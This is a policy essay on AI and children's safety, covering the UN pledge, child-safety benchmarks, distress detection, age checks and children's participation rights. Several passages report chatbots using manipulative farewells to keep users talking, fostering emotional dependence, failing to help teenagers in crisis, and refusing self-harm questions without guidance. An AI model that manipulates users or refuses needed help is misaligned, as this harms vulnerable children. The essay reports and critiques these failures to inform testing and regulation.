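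Its wording is firmest on sexual images, where it says that AI-generated abuse material is increasing "exponentially". The figures it gives, a total for one year and a survey covering one year, can't show a rate of growth, let alone an exponential one. The trend is probably upwards, since the tools have become cheaper and easier to use.

The Panel says that the use of AI companions is far ahead of the evidence, but it points to documented cases of serious harm, including deaths. It calls AI toys "an area of growing concern", which is a reason to study them but not a finding that they harm children. The Panel is also cautious about benefits, saying that AI "could" strengthen children's rights to information, education and expression, given the right safeguards. It warns that keeping minors away from all generative AI would cut them off from useful applications in education and health.

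The Panel acknowledges that most existing research captures "snapshots" of AI's effects on individuals and misses how those effects build up over time. That matters more for children than for most people, because a small daily effect can build up over years as they grow up. The other major scientific review of 2026, the International AI Safety Report, treats human autonomy as a central concern but also leaves important questions about children unanswered, according to Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* (2026).

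The report is preliminary, and the United Nations says the first comprehensive one is due in 2027. By then, the Panel could help governments by stating how confident it is in each finding about children, even if its confidence is often low.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks claims by how confidently a government could say they are true of children. A low rank means that the evidence is weak, not that the harm is small. A rare failure in a conversation about suicide may matter more than a common failure in a maths lesson.

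| Claim | Main evidence | Who took part | Does it show cause? | Strength for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to make sexual images of real children | UNICEF surveys and counts of Grok's images | Internet users aged 12–17 | Cause is not in doubt, but totals are estimates | Strong |
| Friendly, human-like wording makes children feel closer to a chatbot | Kim and colleagues | Ages 11–15 | Yes, for conversations they read | Moderate |
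| An ordinary chatbot improves maths practice but weakens later performance | Trial in Türkiye | Secondary students | Yes, in one trial | Moderate |
| A tutor that gives hints reduces that loss | Trial in Türkiye | Secondary students | Yes, in one trial | Moderate |
| Some teenagers become emotionally dependent on companions | Namvarpour and colleagues | Forum users who gave their age as 13–17 | No | Limited: cases exist, but their frequency is unknown |
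| Manipulative farewells keep users talking | De Freitas and colleagues | Adults | Yes, for staying longer | Limited: strong for adults, untested on children |
| Chatbots relieve loneliness for a short time | Studies cited by the Panel | Not specific to children | In part | Limited |
| Long-term companion use lowers wellbeing | *Living with AI Companions* | Character.AI users in general | No | Weak |
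| AI tutors produce lasting gains in learning | Trial in Türkiye, which found gains in practice | Secondary students | Not for lasting gains | Weak |
| Recommendation systems harm children's wellbeing | EU Kids Online | Ages 10–16 | No | Weak and disputed |
| AI toys or chatbots impair children's development | Concerns raised by the Panel and UNICEF | No long-term study of children | No | Very weak |

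## How could a company show that an AI system is safe for children?

A company can show that it looked for the likely dangers to children, fixed the ones it found, let outsiders check the results and kept measuring after release. This would not prove that a chatbot will never harm a child, because nobody can test every conversation a child might have with it. Many current products would do badly by this standard. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, and the chatbots failed 43 per cent of the safety checks.

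### The AI Child Safety Pledge

In Geneva, Guterres proposed three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

- No company should release such a system without safety tests designed for children and independent oversight.
- No company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, and every company must detect, report and remove them.
- A system that notices a child in distress must "stop and connect them to real human support".

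The pledge still seems to consist of those few sentences. No final text appears to be public, and no company appears to have signed the pledge. UN News describes it only as a call by the Secretary-General. Companies have accepted something close to the second rule before. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed principles against AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2024, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024).

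Guterres introduced the first rule with the words "Prove it is safe", but the rule would require only tests and oversight, not the approval demanded in the campaign statement. He did not say who the overseer would be, whether it could block a release, or what failure rate would count as safe.

### Who will use it, and what could go wrong?

Suppose a company plans to launch a homework chatbot with a minimum age of 13. A child rights impact assessment would start with all the children likely to use it, including those under 13. A nine-year-old might open it on the family tablet, where her brother is already logged in. Companies at UNICEF's July workshop said many AI tools end up on shared household devices, so the company can't assume that each account has only one user. It should also consider children who never use the chatbot but whose photos classmates might upload.

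The company then has to list the risks for each age group, because the same answer can suit one child and not another. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of a child who asks how babies are made. A medically accurate answer may contain far more sexual detail than a seven-year-old needs, but a 15-year-old may need that detail. Younger children are also more likely to type in their home address, and older children are more likely to ask how many pills are dangerous to take.

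An AI system's refusal to answer can also be a risk. Workshop participants complained that companies and regulators often look only at safety and neglect other rights, such as access to information. UNICEF publishes a spreadsheet and step-by-step guide for businesses that want to assess the full range of rights. 5Rights Foundation wants these assessments to cover the whole supply chain. That matters for the homework company because it probably rents its AI model from a bigger firm and knows little about how that firm trained it.

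For each risk, the company should decide before testing what a good answer looks like and how many bad ones it will accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to lower the standard once it sees the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an American testing body, has published its standard in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. It expects a product to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures. It also refuses to average a product's scores, so excellent homework help cannot make up for mishandling suicide.

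### Testing single questions and long conversations

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or situations with a scoring method. The first benchmarks for children mostly used single questions. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for two age groups and found serious failures, but its 200 prompts came from test sets written with adults in mind. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 new prompts for ages 0 to 18. The more interactive models tended to be less appropriate for the child's age, which is a problem for a company that wants its chatbot to be engaging.

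*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also used single prompts, 500 in total. In some, a child wants the AI to be a therapist or a partner, and in others, someone wants help to groom, impersonate or track down a child. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 58 per cent, though its successor, GPT-5.5, did much better. A low average can hide a weakness, however. Claude Fable 5 almost never helped people who wanted to harm children, but it failed on 26 per cent of the prompts about replacing a therapist.

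The same researchers tested a fake model that answered everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." It passed 99.9 per cent of the time. They did this to check their scoring, and they acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure excessive refusal. But a company could get an excellent score with a chatbot that is useless to a frightened child. Arif and colleagues found this problem in practice. When the models had no sign that the user was a child, 84 per cent of their answers to questions in the self-harm category were refusals without adequate guidance.

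Tests that ask a single question also miss failures that appear later in a conversation. For the SAFE-Teen test, clinicians wrote 106 situations, and an AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At a key moment, such as when the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see the effect of the reply. When the teenager argued with a limit the chatbot had set, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, which a test that stopped at the chatbot's first refusal would have missed.

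Telling a chatbot that the user is young prevents many failures, but some kinds much more than others. In Mock and colleagues' test, it cut the overall failure rate from 43 to 25 per cent, and failures involving emotional dependence from 54 to 15 per cent. But the rate of failure to respond stayed at 52 per cent for indirect signs of suicide risk and close to 75 per cent for self-harm. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that giving the child's age improved every model's score on KORA, another benchmark, by 26 points on average, so the models could already behave better with children but did not do so by default.

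Children use AI through apps that have their own filters and settings and may behave differently from the underlying model. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* therefore tested 11 popular apps as released. Ten of them accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without any warning. Apps made for schools did better than companion apps and general assistants. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their actual conversations, so a regulator who read only the documents would have overestimated the apps' safety.

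| Source | Ages | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 single prompts | Serious failures in leading models |
| Xing and colleagues, 2025 | 0–18 | 1,283 prompts, 47 models | More interactive models tended to be less age-appropriate |
| Herlin | 7–17 | Simulated conversations on 25 risks, 32 models | Models failed in nearly half of situations |
| Arif and colleagues, 2026 | 7–11 | 500 single questions and 100 longer scenarios, 13 models | 2.7 to 3.3 out of 5 with no sign of a child; above 3.8 when told the age |
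| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, 2026 | Under 18 | 500 single prompts, 7 models | Failure rates from 2.3 to 58 per cent |
| KORA, apps | 10–17 | 1,144 conversations, 11 apps | 47 per cent of conversations failed |
| Mock and colleagues, 2026 | 13–17 | 32,555 conversations, 18 chatbots | 43 per cent of checks failed; 25 per cent when told the user was a teenager |

These percentages measure different things, so a chatbot that fails 25 per cent of one test is not necessarily safer than one that fails 47 per cent of another. They also depend heavily on AI, because in the longer tests an AI model plays the child, and AI models do most of the marking. Human judges would not settle every case. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues asked a second parent to mark answers that another parent had already marked, the two agreed 78 per cent of the time.

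Another limitation is that testing a chatbot only in English does not show that it is safe for children who use it in other languages. When Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, the answers in Urdu were significantly worse than those in English.

### Correcting faults and letting outsiders check

If the homework chatbot fails, the company can change its instructions, retrain it, remove a feature or switch to a different model. KORA describes how the small company behind an app called Pebble switched to another model provider after seeing its test results, rewrote the app's instructions and ran the test again.

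The second test should include new questions. If engineers keep adjusting a chatbot until it passes a published test, it may answer those questions well without becoming any safer. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have kept some of their prompts unpublished for this reason. The company should also test again whenever it updates the model, because a newer version can be less safe. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on KORA's benchmark.

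An outside reviewer then needs to check the work. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May and compares the institute's role to crash-testing cars. The institute asks a company for information but completes its review even if the company doesn't reply. Where possible, it tests the product through accounts set up for children. It shows the company its findings before publication so that the company can correct factual errors, but the company has no power to approve the report.

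In July, Common Sense Media published a test of the AI answers in Google Search, based on more than 2,600 searches from accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google's features missed or mishandled signs of suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and psychosis, and received the lowest possible rating. Google replied that the searches were "ambiguous and contrived" and that it could not reproduce the results. Common Sense Media answered that the inconsistency was the problem, because a child's life might depend on the answer.

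Google is right that searches chosen to find failures can't show how often ordinary children run into them. But the features also recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023, which is a fault no matter how contrived the search was. Publishing the exact searches, with their dates and answers, would let both sides check the other findings.

The institute's funding is a weakness, because its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, and it reviews products from some of these companies. It says that funders have no control over its results, and its board of advisers excludes their current employees. Common Sense Media has criticised both ChatGPT and Claude, which is reassuring. Even so, a government that adopted Guterres's first rule would do better to pay reviewers from a common fund, so that no reviewer depended on the company it was testing.

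### What would 3,000 perfect tests prove?

Suppose the reviewer runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. If the chatbot failed once in every thousand conversations on average, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The tests therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent, which could still mean about 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

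If a company runs a series of tests and sees no failures, it can estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that failures happen no more than once in a million conversations, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

The result is even weaker evidence of safety in rare but serious situations. If only 30 of the 3,000 conversations were about suicide, the chatbot could still fail in nearly 10 per cent of such conversations. KORA ran four conversations per risk on each app. That is enough to expose a common fault, but an app that passed all four could still fail in about half of conversations involving that risk.

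The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what children say. Three thousand versions of the same question would prove much less than 3,000 different questions. No amount of testing with polite, well-spelled messages would show how the chatbot handles a 13-year-old's slang.

The company therefore has to keep checking after release. For example, in *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. They used an AI model to look for signs of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians read the flagged conversations that the app's own safety filter had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had given no crisis resources. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, and the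 safety filter did not react when the user later wrote only in code. A teenager hiding something from his parents might well do the same, and few testers would think of it.

In such an audit, strangers may read intimate conversations. If the users are children, the company would need to remove names, limit who sees the text and explain the practice in words a child understands. Herlin wants AI companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, since only the companies can currently see when distress appears and how dependence develops. The companies' own audits would be more credible if others could repeat them.

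### What should happen when a child is in distress?

The pledge's third rule depends on recognising distress, which raises the same problem of false alarms as scanning a child's messages. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations involve a real crisis. A system detects 95 per cent of these, the Youth AI Safety Institute's minimum for clear disclosures, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations. It would detect 950 crises and miss 50. It would also raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in eleven would be real.

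A much larger share of a detector's alerts are correct when crises are common among the people it monitors. Clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash and found suicide or self-harm content in six. The detector flagged all six and five others, so more than half of its alerts were correct. Its false alarm rate, 0.8 per cent, was close to the one in the example, but crises were ten times as common, as one would expect on a mental health app. Because there were only six real cases, the detector's true detection rate could be as low as 54 per cent.

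The same thing can happen with laboratory results. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter that detected 97 per cent of the suicide cases in its test set, and 88 per cent of its suicide alerts were correct. But roughly one in seven test examples involved suicide. At the same error rates, the filter would raise about 22,000 false alarms in the million conversations above.

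Taken literally, "stop and connect" would mean interrupting 10,940 conversations and finding a person for each. If the million conversations took place in one day and a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each alert, the company would need about 114 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Some would have to work at night, when many teenagers are awake and worried, and the team would need to cover every language the chatbot supports.

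Stopping can also be the wrong response. The safety checks that clinicians helped write for SAFE-Teen include whether a chatbot asks suitable follow-up questions, such as whether the teenager is safe right now. A chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as a girl writes "I want to die" leaves her alone, even though Guterres calls the rule "never leave a child in crisis alone". It makes more sense to read "stop" as stopping the homework or role-play, while the chatbot keeps talking with her, asks whether she is in danger and helps her reach someone.

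The right threshold for an alert depends on what the company does in response. Showing a helpline number to a boy who was only joking does almost no harm, so a company can do that on weak evidence. It needs stronger evidence, and a person's judgement, before it calls his parents or the emergency services.

OpenAI does something like this for teenagers. When ChatGPT detects possible self-harm, a specialised team reviews the case and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the alerts go to parents with a linked teen account. A teenager who opens an account without telling anyone would still see helplines, but no parent would be alerted.

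When an AI system refers a child to a service or person, that service or person also has to be able to help. Google recommended a disconnected eating disorder helpline, and KORA reports that Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia a crisis hotline that had also been out of service since 2023. A parent or relative is sometimes the wrong person to suggest. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be hurting the child. A quarter told the child to talk to a parent or family member without any qualification, and only 31 per cent clearly suggested an adult who wasn't involved.

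The number of missed children could be much higher than 50, because the 95 per cent standard applies to clear disclosures. In the SAFE-Teen test, chatbots failed about half the time when the signs of suicide risk were indirect. A company that reports a detection rate should therefore give separate figures for clear disclosures and indirect signs.

### How can a company tell who is a child?

If chatbots behave better when they know a user's age, a company has a good reason to find out how old its users are. But every method of age assurance makes some mistakes and reveals some private information.

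| Method | How it goes wrong | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a date of birth | A child types a false year | Low |
| Identity document | A child borrows one; some adults have none | High, since it reveals a name and often an address |
| Payment card | It shows that an adult owns the card, not who is typing | Links the account to financial data |
| Estimating age from a face | It is least reliable near the age limit | Requires a photo or video of the user's face |
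| Inferring age from behaviour | An adult may write like a teenager, and the reverse | Requires monitoring of everyone, including adults |
| Confirmation by a parent | A child may pretend to be the parent | Reveals a family link and tells the parent about the account |

A company using a face check can let fewer children through as adults only by wrongly blocking more adults, and vice versa. In an invented example, a chatbot has 80,000 adult users and 20,000 under 18. The check lets 10 per cent of the children through and blocks 5 per cent of the adults, so 2,000 children get the adult version and 4,000 adults don't. If the company instead required people to look at least 21, the check might let only 1 per cent of the children through but block 15 per cent of the adults. Then 200 children would get the adult version, and 12,000 adults would have to prove their age another way, probably by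 showing a document.

Participants at the UNICEF workshop thought many other protections depended on age assurance, but they named biometrics, credit cards and data collection as problems. They also questioned who should lead the development of better methods. One proposal is to check a person's age once and then issue a digital key that other services can accept. *Safeguarding Children with Responsible AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that Baroness Joanna Shields, a former British minister for internet safety, promoted such a system from the Open Age Alliance at a summit in February. A well-designed key would show the homework chatbot only that the user is under 18. The issuer would still need to do the original check properly, and should not be able to see where people use their keys.

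The company could avoid much of this by giving everyone the version that is safe for children and asking for proof of age only from people who want a different one. Mistakes about age would then mostly inconvenience adults. The companies at the workshop worried that stronger protections might make a product less useful to adults. This is true of a romantic companion, but the protections would make little difference to an adult using a homework helper.

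### Testing for images that are illegal to make

The pledge's second rule is the clearest of the three and one of the hardest to test. The obvious way to test whether an image generator can make sexual pictures of children is to ask it for some. In many countries, even a safety researcher who succeeded would be committing a crime by making or possessing the image. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues left such material out of their benchmark.

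Companies can test an image generator's safety without producing illegal images. They can check whether it refuses requests for abuse images before generating anything, though a more cleverly worded request might still succeed. They can search the training data for known abuse images, and remove nudity from the data of any model that is also trained on images of children. They can also test separately whether the model can produce nude adults and clothed children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so the company should treat it as dangerous.

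None of this proves that a determined user will fail to produce abuse material with the system. To test that, a country would need to let a few authorised testers try, under strict rules about who may see the results and how quickly to destroy them. The UN Joint Statement asks states to criminalise offences involving AI-generated abuse material. If governments do this without an exception for authorised testers, they could make it harder to check whether AI products can generate such material.

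The duty to "detect, report and remove" has limits too. A company can scan the images on its own servers, but it can't delete copies that users have saved, or monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. For those models, the company has to put most of the protection in place before release.

### Is AI like a medicine or a toy?

Guterres's comparison with medicines is less strict than it sounds, because regulators don't require medicines to be harmless. They weigh the benefits against the side effects for a particular illness, dose and age group. A trial with 3,000 patients can also miss rare problems, just as 3,000 test conversations can, which is why doctors keep reporting side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

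That makes medicine a better model for AI than it first appears. A company could seek approval for a specific use, such as maths practice for ages 11 to 14, show that pupils learn more with it, and report serious failures afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because a company can change a chatbot overnight after it is approved, unlike a pill. A pupil can also change the chatbot's purpose by what she says to it, for example by asking a maths tutor about her parents' divorce.

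Ordinary toys are easier to test than AI systems. A tester can measure whether a teddy bear's eye comes off and whether a toddler could choke on it, and repeating the test will give much the same result. An AI toy's eye can be tested the same way, but its conversation can't, because it may differ each time.

Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* reports that fatal hairdryer electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to a total of one over seven years after an American safety organisation introduced tougher standards in the early 1990s. Engineers knew how hairdryers killed people and could build in protection. Some AI failures are also well understood, such as helpline numbers that don't work and apps that accept a child's address without a warning, and companies have little excuse for not fixing them. Emotional dependence is different because researchers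 still can't say which conversations cause it or how much is too much.

### What companies say they do

OpenAI gives the fullest account of its protections. Digital Watch reports that at the February summit, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described age checks, outside review, parental controls, safer default settings for under-18s and a ban on targeted advertising to children. These match several steps of a good assessment, but a list of features shows only that the company has tried. Outsiders can't tell how well the protections work unless OpenAI publishes their failure rates, including the bad ones.

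Speaking privately at UNICEF's workshop, company participants said they had too little incentive to test for child safety before release. Testing costs money and delays a launch, and a company that finds a fault creates a record that a lawyer or journalist could use against it, while a rival that doesn't test has no such record. Participants had similar fears about publishing what they know about how their products affect children, and one suggested disclosing it in stages to people they trust.

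Workshop participants were also confused about basic terms. They were unsure what counts as harmful content in different countries, and one asked whether "child" might mean someone under ten. Product managers felt overwhelmed. Responsibility for AI was spread across "every corner of the company", so a safety team may learn about a new feature late.

Some participants suggested a label or certificate to reward companies that test properly. It could help a school choose between two homework chatbots, and KORA says that one education platform, Skolon, is already adding safety scores to the list of models it offers users. But a voluntary label would mostly attract companies that expect to pass. The makers of the riskiest AI companions could do without one, and a lonely 14-year-old is unlikely to check for it.

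## How can children influence the AI systems that affect them?

Children can influence AI by answering surveys, advising on draft rules, testing products, making complaints and, occasionally, sitting on decision-making bodies. Governments have a legal duty to listen to them, but that duty does not apply directly to companies. Children contributed to General comment No. 25, the UN's main guidance on their rights online. There seems to be no well-documented case of their views changing an AI product or law, and no sign that they helped to draft the coalition's founding declaration.

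### What Article 12 grants

Article 12 of the Convention gives every child who can form a view the right to express it freely "in all matters affecting the child". Governments must give that view "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The article also gives children the chance to be heard in court cases and official proceedings, directly or through a representative.

Suppose a program flags a 15-year-old's essay as AI-written, and her state school wants to suspend her. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 12* (2009) lists suspensions among the proceedings in which article 12(2) of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to be heard (paragraph 67), so the school has to hear her side. The right also belongs to groups, such as a class or all the children of a country (paragraph 9), so a ministry choosing a chatbot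 for every secondary school should ask pupils about it.

There is no minimum age for expressing a view. Officials should presume that a child can form one (paragraph 20), and a very young child may express it through play, drawing or body language (paragraph 21). For example, a four-year-old who keeps shutting her talking bear in a cupboard is arguably expressing a view about it.

The weight given to a child's view depends on the child's age and maturity. Age alone cannot determine it, because understanding also depends on experience, information and support (paragraph 29). Maturity means the ability to understand the implications of a particular matter (paragraph 30), so one child's views can deserve different weight on different questions. A 12-year-old who talks to an AI companion every night may know better than officials do how it behaves when she tries to leave, but she may not know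 what the company could do with those conversations in ten years. Adults who consult her should explain this before asking for her views.

The right to be heard means that decision-makers must consider children's views, even if they decide against them. If a child can form a reasonable and independent view, the Committee wants decision-makers to treat it as "a significant factor" (paragraph 44) alongside other factors, including the child's best interests. A regulator could ban a companion app that most of its teenage users want to keep, as long as it told them the outcome and explained how it had considered their views (paragraph 45). Children may also decline to give a view (paragraph 16).

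Like the Convention's other rights, this one applies to companies only through governments. Under paragraph 17 of General comment No. 25, states should ensure that digital service providers engage with children and consider their views when developing products.

### What children in 49 countries said

5Rights' *Me & AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries, the largest recent attempt to put children's views before the Global Dialogue. 5Rights lists ten organisations behind the survey, including the UN human rights office, Save the Children and Plan International. Girls made up 54 per cent of respondents and boys 43 per cent.

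A reference group of 13 children and young people suggested topics, discussed the results in two focus groups, and helped write the recommendations. Every question was multiple choice, and children could pick more than one answer.

| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| What worries you most about AI? | Fake information (68%), loss of critical thinking (42%), AI replacing jobs (35%), AI using private information (35%) |
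| What should AI never be allowed to do? | Create fake images or videos of people (60%), manipulate children or make them addicted by design (53%), collect personal data (53%) |
| What should AI never replace? | Family time (69%), teachers (66%), friendships (61%) |
| Who should be responsible for making AI safe and good for children? | AI companies (50%), parents and families (41%), governments (37%) |
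| What should make AI safer for children? | Stronger laws (52%), better protection of privacy (52%) |

Forty-two per cent of the children said AI reduces their time with friends and family, and 14 per cent said AI increases or improves it. The children were more open to AI in health care, where only 41 per cent said it should never replace doctors and therapists.

The answers depend a good deal on the question. When asked about their main worries, 22 per cent chose manipulation, but 53 per cent picked manipulative design from a list of things to forbid. 5Rights publicised the second result, which is accurate, but a company could give a very different impression by quoting the first.

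The sample is a bigger problem. The main text of the report does not explain how the organisers found the children or how many lived in each country. The average is 23 per country, far too few to compare countries such as Kenya and Spain. If the whole sample were random, its margin of error would be about three percentage points. But if the children came mainly through the organisers' own networks, as seems likely, the error could be much larger and nobody could calculate it. About 58 per cent of the children surveyed used chatbots, whereas 38 per cent of those in UNICEF's ten-country survey had ever used any AI. AI spread between the two surveys, but the gap also suggests that this survey reached unusually well-connected children.

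UN News concluded more broadly from the survey that children want to be heard before adults make the decisions (*'Ask us first'*, Global Issues, 2026). The main text gives no percentage for this demand, which comes from the 13 members of the reference group. Oddly, none of the report's eight recommendations would give children a permanent role.

In a much larger consultation, nearly 54,000 children and young people in 184 countries answered a poll on U-Report, UNICEF's messaging service, according to UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People*. The resulting document, Generation Unlimited's *Statement from Children and Young People*, raises the same concerns about misinformation and reliance on chatbots. It also warns that unequal access to AI could widen the gap between those with digital skills and those without. The 49-country survey was unlikely to pick up this concern because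 its list of worries did not include access.

The larger number does not make the poll representative. It would still miss children without a phone, and "young people" in UN usage includes adults up to 24. Better evidence that children care about AI comes from a smaller UNICEF project in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that researchers asked children aged 10 to 17 about digital life in general, and AI came up in all seven countries.

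### Five ways to take part

Children's influence depends on when adults ask for their views and whether anyone has to reply. The responses in the table are based on the Committee's advice that decision-makers should report the outcome and explain how they used children's views.

| Method | What children can change | What the company or regulator should do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Which problems it tackles first | Publish the results and its plans for each main concern |
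| Youth panel | The content of a draft policy or law | Answer each recommendation in writing |
| Design workshop | Features and wording before release | Show the children the revised product and explain which ideas it rejected |
| Complaint | A particular decision or fault | Investigate, give reasons, put the fault right and allow an appeal |
| Seat on an oversight body | Priorities, investigations or approvals, if the seat carries a vote | Share the same papers with every member and record why it overruled a child's advice |

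Surveys work best early in the lawmaking process. The European Union plans to publish the results of a child-friendly survey on its proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, in December 2026. By then, Parliament and the Council will already be discussing the proposal. Children's answers can still affect amendments, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether those answers affected the original draft.

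In Scotland, the charity Children's Parliament invited children aged 8 to 14 to answer a survey meant to inform the country's AI strategy, according to YouthLink Scotland's *Children's Parliament Artificial Intelligence Survey*. It also worked in depth with children from Shetland, Glasgow, Doune and Leith, as the Scottish AI Alliance's *Children and AI Project* describes. If a survey shows that many children distrust a product, researchers can then find out why by talking with them.

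Youth panels usually advise organisations that can only make recommendations. *AI and Us* (2025), from Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO), reports what ten teenagers on its youth panel said about AI in short online sessions. They could influence what the ombudsman recommended, but the Irish government would still decide whether to act.

Design workshops bring children closest to the product. For example, pupils trying the homework chatbot from the previous section might point out that its helpline message sounds like a telling-off. The company could fix that in an afternoon, but it is much less likely to let pupils decide whether it makes money by keeping children online.

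A complaint is different because the child chooses the subject and the timing. General comment No. 25 says national human rights institutions should be able to investigate children's complaints about the digital environment (paragraph 31). A boy who challenges an AI tutor's wrong score could get his mark corrected and expose a fault that affects thousands of others. Complaints are also the method most likely to come with a legal duty to respond. A government could extend that duty to the other methods, for example by requiring regulators to answer a youth panel within 60 days.

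Giving children seats on oversight bodies is the least developed option. 5Rights' *Youth engagement* describes a youth advisory board that helps set the organisation's strategy and contributes to its governance, but 5Rights is a campaign group and cannot compel companies to act. A regulator that wanted to include children would have to decide whether a 16-year-old member could vote, see confidential test results and miss school for meetings.

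### Have children's views changed anything?

The best-documented case is General comment No. 25. *Our Rights in a Digital World*, by 5Rights, reports that 27 partner organisations ran workshops for the Committee's consultation of children. The Committee then quoted the children in the final text, including one who asked about personal data: "Why collect it? How is it being collected?"

Children's influence is easier to trace in paragraph 16, where the Committee reports that they valued digital technology as a way to make their voices heard. It then immediately recommends that states give children digital means to express their views, anonymously where needed. Children also contributed to a version of the general comment for readers their own age, according to 5Rights' explanatory notes, *UNCRC General Comment No. 25*.

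Children's words clearly reached the people writing the standard, but it is less certain that they changed it, because governments and adult experts also commented and may have asked for the same things. Proving that they did would require an earlier draft, a record of what the children said about it, and a later change that matched their comments.

Other consultations have produced demands but no documented results. Angelo reports in *Filipino youth call for safer AI in digital childhood* that nearly 300 children and young people in the Philippines issued a position paper calling for AI reforms. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) announced a manifesto by 95 young people for an event under France's G7 presidency. Even if a government later does what these young people asked, someone else may have persuaded it.

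### Objections

The Committee criticises consultations that let children speak but give their views no weight, and those in which adults tell children what to say (paragraph 132). CRIN, the Child Rights International Network, adds that participation should not be limited to one-off consultations or to issues that adults have defined. Me & AI can be criticised on some of these grounds, though its organisers took suggestions from the reference group and promised to post updates for the children who took part.

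A public record of how officials responded to children's recommendations would make it easier to spot consultations that had no effect. UNICEF's *From Children's Voices to Action*, a youth-led paper, calls for scorecards and ways for children to track decisions. Even a simple list of recommendations, with the official reply beside each one, would embarrass a ministry that had ignored them all.

Another objection is that the children who join panels are rarely typical. All 13 members of the survey's reference group came from the advisory boards of two of the organisers. The Committee notes that youth parliaments and children's councils involve relatively few children (paragraph 127). Events for "youth" may also include few children, and delegates in their twenties have little recent experience of being a young child. Global Issues' *Youth advocates gather in New York to launch new AI standards*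 (2026) reports that more than 600 young people met at UN headquarters in August and presented a declaration on AI policy.

A panel of ten children can find faults in an AI system, since one deaf pupil is enough to discover that a tutoring app has no captions, but estimating what share of children want a ban on AI companions requires a proper random sample. Organisers can also seek out children whom panels miss. Terre des Hommes' *Launch of Our New Report* describes focus groups with 155 children and young people in several countries, including some who had fled Ukraine.

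The objection that taking part burdens children is harder to answer. A 13-year-old should not have to spend her Saturdays finding faults in a product that a wealthy company plans to sell to her friends. 5Rights Foundation and its allies want companies to be responsible for the risks, and only 22 per cent of the children in the 49-country survey thought children should be responsible for making AI safe.

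The company should therefore do its own safety tests first and ask children only what adults cannot judge well, such as whether children understand a privacy notice. The Committee also warns against interviewing children more often than necessary, particularly about harmful events (paragraph 24). A girl whose classmates made a fake nude of her should not have to relive it in a workshop to teach engineers that such images are harmful. A company also should not be able to defend an unsafe chatbot by saying that its youth panel liked it.

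### What part did children have in the coalition?

Children appear to have had no formal part in drafting the founding declaration, and only a small one in launching the coalition. Neither UNICEF nor the French Foreign Ministry mentions any child taking part, and 5Rights, which had good reason to publicise children's involvement, does not claim that any helped to write the text. Their one known contribution to the launch was the prerecorded video that Dittmer and colleagues describe. A member state may have consulted children in its own country before signing, but none of the founders mentions this.

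The wider Dialogue had the same gap. Linda Bonyo, who runs the African organisation Lawyers Hub, co-chaired its session on human rights. She acknowledged that the voices of Generations Z and Alpha "may not be in this room today", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

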